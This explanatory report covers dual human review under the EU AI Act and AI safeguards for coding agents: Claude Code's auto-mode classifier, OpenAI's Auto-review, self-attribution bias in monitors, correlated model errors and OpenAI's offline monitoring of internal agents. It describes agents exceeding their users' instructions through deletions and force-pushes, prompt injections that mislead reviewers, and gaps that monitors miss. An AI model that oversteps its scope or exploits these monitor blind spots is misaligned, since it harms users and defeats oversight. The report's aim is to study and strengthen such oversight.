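Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, in which software recognizes people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule has wide exceptions. It doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities, the most likely users of the technology, can be exempt where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two people may be the person operating the system, and an automatic log of the two verifications may be enough. The law therefore requires two people but doesn't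 require either to be a dedicated monitor.

The rule doesn't apply yet, either. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That law moved the obligations for this class of high-risk system to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Commission had wanted the date to depend on when technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on a fixed one (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

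Requiring two people to confirm a match makes sense when a false match can put an innocent person in a police cell. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and they work independently, both will wrongly confirm only 1%. But requiring both to confirm also means missing more true matches. If each reviewer confirms 90% of them, both will confirm only 81%.

The 1% figure assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful here. Software that searches a large database returns the closest face it finds, so a false match will often be someone who really looks like the suspect, and a resemblance that fools one reviewer is likely to fool the other. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, together they let through 5% of false matches instead of 1%. Both also know that a computer proposed the match, so each is making an informed check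 of the software's answer even if neither sees the other's.

The Act's wording has another weakness, which is that it requires two confirmations but has no rule about refusals. If two reviewers disagree, an agency could ask a third, which raises the share of false matches that get through from 1% to about 3%, even if the reviewers are fully independent. An agency that asked up to five people, and stopped when two had said yes, would let through about 8%, hardly better than one reviewer. Fixing the number of reviewers in advance and recording every refusal would help.

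The best-known study of combining face judgments was published in 2018 by Jonathon Phillips of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and colleagues. They gave difficult pairs of photographs to professional forensic examiners, other groups of people and four face recognition algorithms. Each person and algorithm independently rated how likely it was that the two photographs showed the same person, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The averaged ratings of several examiners were substantially more accurate than those of one examiner. But averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave more accurate results than averaging two examiners' ratings.

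The experiment partly supports the Act's drafters, because a second qualified person does help if she judges independently. But it tested a different procedure from the one in the Act. The examiners did not know the algorithm's result, and averaging takes into account how confident each judge is. If one reviewer answers +3 and the other −1 on a scale from −3 (different people) to +3 (same person), the average leans toward a match, but under the Act the match fails. The stricter rule is defensible when a mistake is so serious, but it discards information that an arbiter could use.

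The result about the algorithm makes sense if people and software make mistakes on different faces, and later work suggests they do. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared forensic examiners, neural networks and *super-recognizers*, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognize faces. All three were similarly accurate, at a high level, but reached their answers differently. Examiners were slow and careful, and rarely expressed high confidence. Super-recognizers were fast and confident, and tended to answer "same person". The networks differed from both. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognizers' answers clustered at the confident end of the scale, and that examiners agreed with each other more than super-recognizers did.

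Two super-recognizers would therefore be a poor choice for the Act's purposes, however accurate each is on average, because both tend to err toward "same person," which is the error the second check is meant to stop. One examiner and one super-recognizer might do better, although neither paper tested such pairs under a rule that both must confirm. High agreement among examiners may mean that they are right about the same faces, or that the same training leads them to the same mistakes.

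### What the second person has to work with

Radiologists seem to gain more from a second check than nurses do, partly because the benefit is measured differently. Screening programs count each cancer that only the second reader reported. The Sydney observers counted errors that remained after the check, so a mistake that the second nurse corrected was recorded only as a dose without an error. Counting corrections at the bedside would have made the nurses' second checks look more effective.

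The rest of the difference is probably real. The second radiologist has the same image as the first and can redo the whole judgment. The second nurse may be looking at a syringe that her colleague has already filled, and she can't identify a clear liquid by sight. To check it properly, she needs the vial, the chart, the dose calculation and time to go through them. Reading images is also the radiologist's main task at that time, whereas the nurse has left other work to help.

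A hospital can choose where to spend that time. If an item contains an error with probability r, one second check catches on average

r(1 − p₁)c

errors. Blinding and good staff raise c. Picking the right items raises r, and the range there is much greater: the 50-fold difference between MASAI's two groups dwarfs anything that blinding could do. The Sydney nurses may have been doing the same thing informally when they asked for help with doses that worried them. This works only as long as the sorting is good, since an error in the wrong pile gets one look or none. About 13% of the Norwegian cancers found at screening had scores below 10 and would have gone to a single reader, who would have known that the software was not worried.

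## Coding agents: the user's approval compared with a separate checker

A *coding agent* is an AI model that edits files and runs commands on a computer to carry out a request such as "fix this bug". Most of its actions are harmless, but a single wrong command can delete a database or publish a password. The user can approve each risky action before it happens, though the agent may ask her dozens or hundreds of times a day. Alternatively, a second model can check the actions for her. The AI company Anthropic offers both arrangements in its coding agent, Claude Code, and has tested them on the same dangerous commands. The user is the operator in both, and the second model is a monitor model.

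### Approval fatigue

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files freely but has to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Manual mode was the usual starting mode until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and suggests that many do so by reflex.

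The 97% figure is weak evidence of that. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user still approves 99.9% of actions. The ways users avoid the requests are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules cover anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice means almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. The approval rate excludes the actions these users allowed without being asked.

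To find out whether people read what they approve, someone has to plant a dangerous request and see how they respond. Anthropic did this in 2026, after building a replacement for the user's approval.

### How the classifier works

The replacement, *auto mode*, appeared as an option in March 2026 and became the default for most paid plans on August 14. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that starts in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic's March engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains the design.

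Fixed rules first sort the agent's actions. Reading and searching files needs no check, and neither does anything the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow every command. Edits to files inside the project folder also need no check, because programmers can review and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier copies. Everything else goes to the *classifier*, the model that decides whether an action may run. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. In current versions, the classifier also checks edits to some sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings.

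The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model quickly gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If this stage allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. The classifier therefore blocks an action only when both stages flag it. As with two watchers who must agree, this reduces false alarms and increases misses.

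The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively for a dangerous action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. It also does not receive the text of files and web pages the agent has read, because that text can contain a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has planted to hijack the agent. Withholding the text keeps it from misleading the classifier directly. A separate filter scans the text and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

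Hiding this material is a form of blinding, like hiding the first radiologist's opinion from the second. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier everything, but it did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen version, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. The classifier and the agent are also both Claude models, so they may share blind spots that blinding does not fix.

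When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user, who can resume it by approving the action. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try again without interrupting anyone, so the designers can choose a more cautious classifier than a user would otherwise tolerate. False alarms from Tesla's monitors and the second readers of mammograms were more disruptive.

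### The March error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions:

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Misses on overstepping actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduced the false alarms from about 850 to 40 but raised the misses from three or four to about nine of the 52 cases, or 17%. That rate is imprecise because the sample is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. The sample therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

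In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. Its next study tested how many people review actions that carefully.

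### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

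The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The company also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the person had approved, while people refused only six that the classifier had allowed. These four numbers are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Person caught it | Person missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
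| Classifier missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Based on the table, adding the user's approval to the classifier would raise detection from 89.0% to 89.6%, for a total of 943 commands caught. Adding the classifier to the user's approval would raise detection from 13.6% to 89.6%.

The user adds even less than her low detection rate would suggest. If she were as likely to catch the classifier's 116 misses as any other dangerous command, she would have caught 13.6% of them, or about 16. She caught six, so *c* is only about 5%. If the 1,053 trials were independent, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the article does not report how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few dozen, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the gap. The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless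 to both people and models.

The calculation also assumes that people would read requests just as carefully with the classifier running. If they knew about it, they might read less carefully, as partners did in the Berlin chemical plant, and then even six catches would be an overestimate.

### Why the testers missed so much

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more approval requests, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate did not change. This approval fatigue resembles the vigilance decrement in laboratory monitoring tasks, except that the user has to respond to every event and nearly always gives the same response.

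Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result, though. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, or 36 of the 910 they missed. Most testers were already approving dangerous commands when they were fresh. They may have brought the habit from other software or not recognized the danger. The decline may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because a tester who clicks without reading gets through more requests and so is more likely to reach the fiftieth.

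The testers had little reason to read the commands carefully. The code was not theirs, they would never use it again, and wiping a disposable test environment harms nobody. Someone with her own unsaved work on the machine would presumably be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were unusually easy to recognize as dangerous. The net effect of these conditions is unclear, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

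The study is much less informative about separating the operator from the watcher, because it changed two things at once. The commands were approved either by a human who was also doing the coding task or by a classifier that had no other task. Nobody tested a person whose only job was to review the requests. Such a person might catch far more than 13.6%, as the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests, or might tire after half an hour. Having some of the testers review requests from other testers' sessions would have helped answer the question.

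The classifier also had the advantage of a written policy listing more than 20 kinds of action to block. The testers did not know that dangerous commands were the focus. A fairer comparison would give a person the same list and the same instruction to look for violations.

Anthropic also did not report how often the testers refused harmless requests, so the comparison leaves out false alarms. Real users reject about 3% of requests. If the testers refused ordinary requests at that rate, they were only about four or five times as likely to refuse a clearly dangerous command as an ordinary one. That would suggest that they could hardly tell the two apart at the speed they were working, and that urging them to refuse more often would mostly have produced false alarms.

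Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and auto mode helps people use it more. The company says business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic therefore has a motive to present manual approval unfavorably, although a competitor or university could easily check the study's basic finding. Willison (2026), a programmer who often criticizes the security of coding agents, accepted that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. He pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation.

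If the extra pull requests mean that agents do more work when users stop watching each step, agents will also attempt more dangerous actions. In the study, users missed 86% of them and the classifier missed 11%, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions before auto mode let more through than user approval does.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from customers who allow such use of their data. It had a model grade the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

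The difference agrees with the tester study, but it is observational. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the users who chose it may have had different skills or given the agent safer work. The percentages are also shares of *flagged* sessions, so a lower rate could still mean more serious harms in total. For example, if users had 1,000 flagged sessions in manual mode, a rate of 6.3% would mean 63 serious harms. If the same users had run the agent for longer in auto mode and produced 3,000 flagged sessions, a rate of 2.4% would mean 72. The number of sessions in each mode would help to rule this out, but the company did not publish it.

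In three reported cases, the classifier stopped an agent inside Anthropic. In one, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. These cases show that the classifier can prevent expensive accidents, but they don't show how often it fails to prevent them.

### Dangers that are harder to see

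The planted commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous. Outside researchers have since tested auto mode on less obviously dangerous commands, and the results were much worse.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, such as which of several files to clean up. The agent carried out 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. One reason was that 37% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach auto mode's classifier. When the agent could not use the expected command, it often made the same change by editing a file. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 32% of the harmless ones.

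These figures are compatible with the 17% from March, since Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases and real requests are usually clearer. But they show that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of danger. They also date from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In a later pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before it was changed and 7% afterward. Some of the attacks had guided the changes, but in a separate set that Anthropic never saw, auto mode also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed.

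Another weakness appears when a command looks harmless. Programmers often run a short command such as "make clean", which carries out whatever instructions a file in the project contains. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it could delete the source code. A person or model judging only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, so blocking the twin was always a false alarm. They compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, which runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, records what it does and shows a summary to a reviewer model. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state.

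| Check used inside Claude Code | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Both systems used the same agent and the same reviewer model, neither made by Anthropic, so the comparison tests auto mode's design, not the product customers use. Wu and colleagues also built the winning system, but a further experiment supports their explanation. In it, the reviewer needed better information, not just more caution, to tell dangerous commands from their harmless twins. When the reviewer had the whole conversation but no record of the command's effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the record, those rates fell to 7.8% and 1.0%.

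The user sees the same uninformative command in the permission request. She could open the file and read it, but nobody who gets a hundred requests a day will do that each time. If she and the classifier both judge by the command, they are likely to miss the same problems, which may be one reason people caught so few of the classifier's misses. Nobody has yet tested whether users would do better if they saw a summary of the command's effects.

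Willison had raised a similar objection in August. A malicious software package could contain instructions for the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, and the fetching tool could steal the user's data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this and preferred to run agents where they have no access to anything worth stealing. Caper takes the same precaution by cutting off the network during its trial run, because no system can undo the leak of a password.

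Auto mode also offers little protection against a user who asks for something foolish, whereas a colleague might object to the request itself. *Ajar* (2026), another outside test, found that auto mode allowed every action presented to it when the instruction came in the user's message. This is mostly by design, since the classifier's job is to stop the agent from exceeding its orders.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

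OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer where it can edit certain files but cannot use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer model decides whether to allow it, in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals the agent found another way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, who would otherwise have received 720 requests.

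The reviewer's approval rate is 99%, compared with 97% for human users of Claude Code. This is another reason not to treat a high approval rate as proof of carelessness.

Trębacz and colleagues also give a reason other than tiredness to separate the roles. Developers train the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat the approval step as one more obstacle. A reviewer whose only job is to judge the action is not under that pressure.

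OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what the reviewer should read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives the agent's visible messages and the output of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing information itself. This reviewer can therefore find out where job abc123 came from, which Anthropic's classifier cannot do. But it also reads text that an agent or an attacker might have written to persuade it, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

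Auto-review's error rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's because it refused 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's request in artificial cases, while Anthropic's 83% came from real ones. Auto-review also doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. Wu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would not have reached it.

The one direct comparison is a prompt injection study that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This difference is weak evidence about the two reviewers, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with all checks turned off, which left auto mode almost nothing to catch. The OpenAI figures are more useful for judging what a reviewer adds. Without checks,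 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so Auto-review stopped about seven in ten of those that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the figure may already have changed.

Real accidents loosely support the same conclusion. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes the company's Thibault Sottiaux, who said that this happened most often when users had given the agent full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many people work that way.

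### Where the user's attention is useful

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users review plans more carefully.

That is probably right, although the two rejections mean different things. A user may reject a plan because she has thought of something better or forgot to mention a requirement, and in neither case has she caught a failure. Nobody has planted dangerous plans to see how many people notice. But one plan in ordinary language is easier to check than a hundred commands, and it concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than any classifier does. In March, the classifier's typical mistake was to misjudge what the user had agreed to. If the plan mentions the force-push, she can decide in advance whether to allow it.

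In an October 2026 experiment, however, people deferred to an agent on larger decisions too. For Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. They made five choices, each between two reasonable options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The researchers randomly decided which option the agent would favor and did not tell the analysts. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports that about half of those surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's.

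Both options were defensible, so the analysts were not wrong to follow the agent, and they might have resisted a harmful option. But the result weakens the idea that people keep control by making the important decisions while the agent handles the details. Someone who reads the agent's plan before forming her own view is making an informed check, and she risks deferring to the agent just as a radiologist risks deferring to the software after seeing its rating.

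A user can also choose to review only a few kinds of action. Claude Code lets her require that it ask her before running chosen commands, such as sending code to a shared server, while auto mode handles the rest. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar system that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over the office chat. This was closer to a human monitor separate from the user than anything in the tester study, but the engineer dropped the project when auto mode arrived, and the article gives no detection rates for it.

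Anthropic's Claude Code team now applies the same idea to finished code. Automated tests and AI reviewers examine each change, and people approve the riskier ones, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). The team aims to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverted changes, according to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). Both measures count only the failures that someone eventually discovers. A team that cuts back its review could also discover fewer of its failures, so its numbers would look just as good for a while. The team could check whether its reviewers still find faults by planting a few known ones among the changes.

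## AI models that monitor other AI models

A developer can also ask a coding agent, in the same conversation, whether the change it just finished is safe, and some agents already review their own code this way. This takes less compute than running a separate monitor model such as the auto mode classifier, because the agent has already processed the conversation. But models judge their own work too leniently, and a second model may miss the same problems as the first.

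### When an agent rates its own action

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the layout of the conversation implies that the model took it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same actions under different conditions. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in a new conversation as material from the user. In the "previous turn" condition, it appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

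The researchers tested 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly on coding and computer-use tasks. In one task, the models fixed real software bugs and rated how correct each fix was. In another, the researchers hid comments in the code that encouraged the models to write insecure code. They kept the cases where this worked, then asked the models how risky the change was and whether to approve it. The models also rated the risk of leaking confidential documents by email and of responding to phishing messages and fake technical support.

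In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure change. In the email task, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the leak was its own. Reversals like this were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the other direction. Every model showed the bias in some task, though not in all, and letting a model reason for longer did not reliably reduce it.

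The bug fixes give the clearest measure, because the researchers could run tests to see which ones worked. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a better rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the ratings of working and failing fixes follow bell curves of the same width, signal detection theory converts this score into a catch rate at any chosen rate of false alarms:

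| Where the model saw its own fix | AUROC | Failing fixes caught at 1% false alarms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 | 83% |
| As its own earlier reply | 0.92 | 37% |
| In the reply that also rated it | 0.89 | 28% |

When asked in a new conversation, the model is about as good as the manager's watcher who catches 80% of failures, but it catches barely a quarter when asked in the same reply. These calculated percentages are rough because ratings out of 10 do not follow neat curves, but they show how much a seemingly small drop in AUROC can matter. The bias raised the ratings of failing fixes more than it changed those of working ones, so the developer misses more failures without getting many fewer false alarms.

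Developers can avoid this bias simply by showing the action to a fresh instance of the same model in a new conversation. What they tell the model about authorship matters much less. A given model's average rating of an insecure change typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the instructions in the new conversation attributed the change to the model itself, to another model or to nobody.

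Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's tendency to defend choices they have already made. They do not establish its cause, but they think these models were very unlikely to be covering for themselves deliberately. A developer who finds a model approving its own bad actions therefore can't conclude that the model is hiding something.

### Why ordinary tests miss the bias

Developers usually test a monitor model on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote, and the bias is much weaker on these. On another model's fixes, the two formats that had scored 0.92 and 0.89 both scored 0.99, so a developer who tested only on those fixes would see no reason to start a new conversation.

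She might then set the alarm threshold for a 1% false alarm rate and expect to catch 83% of failing fixes. Once the model started rating its own fixes, she would catch about 28%, and she would see no increase in false alarms to warn her. She could avoid this by testing the monitor on work from the same agent it will watch, in the same format.

The 0.99 scores call for some caution because the paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating. The text describes one monitor, Claude Sonnet 4, but according to a figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the comparison involves two different monitors. However, the researchers also had each model rate every other model's work, and the inflation was again greatest when a model rated its own.

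The tasks were also short and simple, and the researchers had to induce most of the harmful actions. The size of the bias is unknown for long working sessions in which a model goes wrong without prompting.

### How different the monitor has to be

A fresh instance has the same training as the agent, so it may misunderstand the same things. The developer needs to know *c*, the share of the agent's mistakes that the monitor catches. Research on how often models make the same mistakes gives some idea of *c*.

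Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency. Two models answer the same questions, and they agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. The measure is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what independent mistakes would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time should agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

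For two models with the same accuracy p, a little algebra turns this into the quantity the developer wants:

c = (1 − k)p.

When k is 0.5, the second model is right on only 45% of the questions that the first gets wrong, instead of 90%. This makes it half as useful as a check, although its own accuracy is unchanged.

Goel and colleagues refined the measure to include how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

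Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |
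| Extra agreement if the same company made both | 2 points | 7 points |

The last row is the most useful for choosing a monitor. Buying the monitor from another company lowers the agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the overlap remains. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a basic design added another 8 points to the agreement. A different brand does not guarantee a noticeably different model. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

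These figures probably overstate the problem for a monitor. They measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, so they do not give *c*. Some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because two models that both give the right answer would then count as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most and could explain part of the trend that both research groups found.

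The overlap has persisted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models also had a vote, which probably accounts for some of that gap. Still, a developer with one good reviewer should not expect to improve on it by taking a majority vote of many models.

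Both 2025 papers also tested models as judges, which is closer to monitoring. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of the reason was that the more similar models were often more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, getting 51% right compared with the small Qwen model's 41%.

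According to Kim and colleagues, an AI judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, and rejects a right answer when it would have got the question wrong. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones.

A developer should at least use a fresh instance of the model as the monitor, and a different model is probably somewhat better. But neither paper tested reviewers of an agent's actions, and the exam questions two models both get wrong may not predict which dangerous commands they would both miss. Giving the monitor different evidence may help more than using a model from another developer. In the experiments with Caper, the same reviewer model made much better decisions when it had a record of what a command had actually done.

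### Trust and ability

A *trusted monitor* is a model that developers consider safe, often because it is less capable, and use to review a stronger model they are less sure of. The monitor is less likely to share the stronger model's faults, but it is also less able to interpret what it reviews.

A made-up example shows how the choice can go either way. An agent answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. The monitor answers them too and objects whenever it disagrees. One candidate is as accurate as the agent but makes similar mistakes, and the other is weaker but more different:

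| Monitor | Accuracy | k | Agent's mistakes caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and similar | 90% | 0.5 | 45 | 45 |
| Weak and different | 80% | 0.2 | 54 | 154 |

The weaker monitor catches more of the agent's mistakes but raises more than three times as many false alarms. If its k were also 0.5, it would catch only 15 mistakes and raise 115 false alarms, so the stronger monitor would be better on both counts. The developer therefore has to measure how much each monitor's mistakes overlap with the agent's.

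The example leaves out the main reason to want a trusted monitor, which is that a model might misbehave on purpose. A newer version of the same model, used as the monitor, might let the misbehavior pass, and its accuracy on exam questions would not reveal this. The more a developer worries about deliberate misbehavior, the more sense it makes to choose a less capable monitor that it trusts. The developer can also use both kinds of monitor and accept the extra false alarms.

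### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

AI companies face this choice internally, where agents write most of the code and help to train new models. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. It used its most capable model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to read the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and commands. OpenAI also ran older models on the same records.

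*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report, that the monitor reviewed conversations within about 30 minutes of when they ended. This is *offline* monitoring, which looks for harmful actions after they have happened. OpenAI said that a shorter delay could eventually let it check actions before they run, as Auto-review does for some of its customers' agents.

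SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system covered tens of millions of conversations over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were testing the system. OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed these alerts, which averaged about 45 a week, a workload a few people could handle carefully. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming against the company.

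That zero is hard to interpret without knowing what share of such cases the monitor would catch. If it caught half, it would still have a 6% chance of missing all of four separate cases. As evidence of its catch rate, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every incident employees reported on their own, as well as others they had not reported. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a review by the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. The monitor may miss the same subtle cases as the employees and still flag everything they report.

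High coverage also depends on what the company counts. Internal OpenAI models later caused a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's monitoring did not identify it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the monitors that read agents' reasoning had not been running on the cybersecurity tests involved. A better monitor model would therefore not have helped.

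By October, OpenAI had added more layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. The company also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Meanwhile, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute indicating that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

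People can be slow to stop an AI agent even when a monitor alerts them quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The agent's run ended two and a half hours after that. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the person started reviewing, so a faster monitor would have saved little time. OpenAI could have saved more by deciding beforehand who may stop a run and how much evidence they need.

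### From a flag to a person

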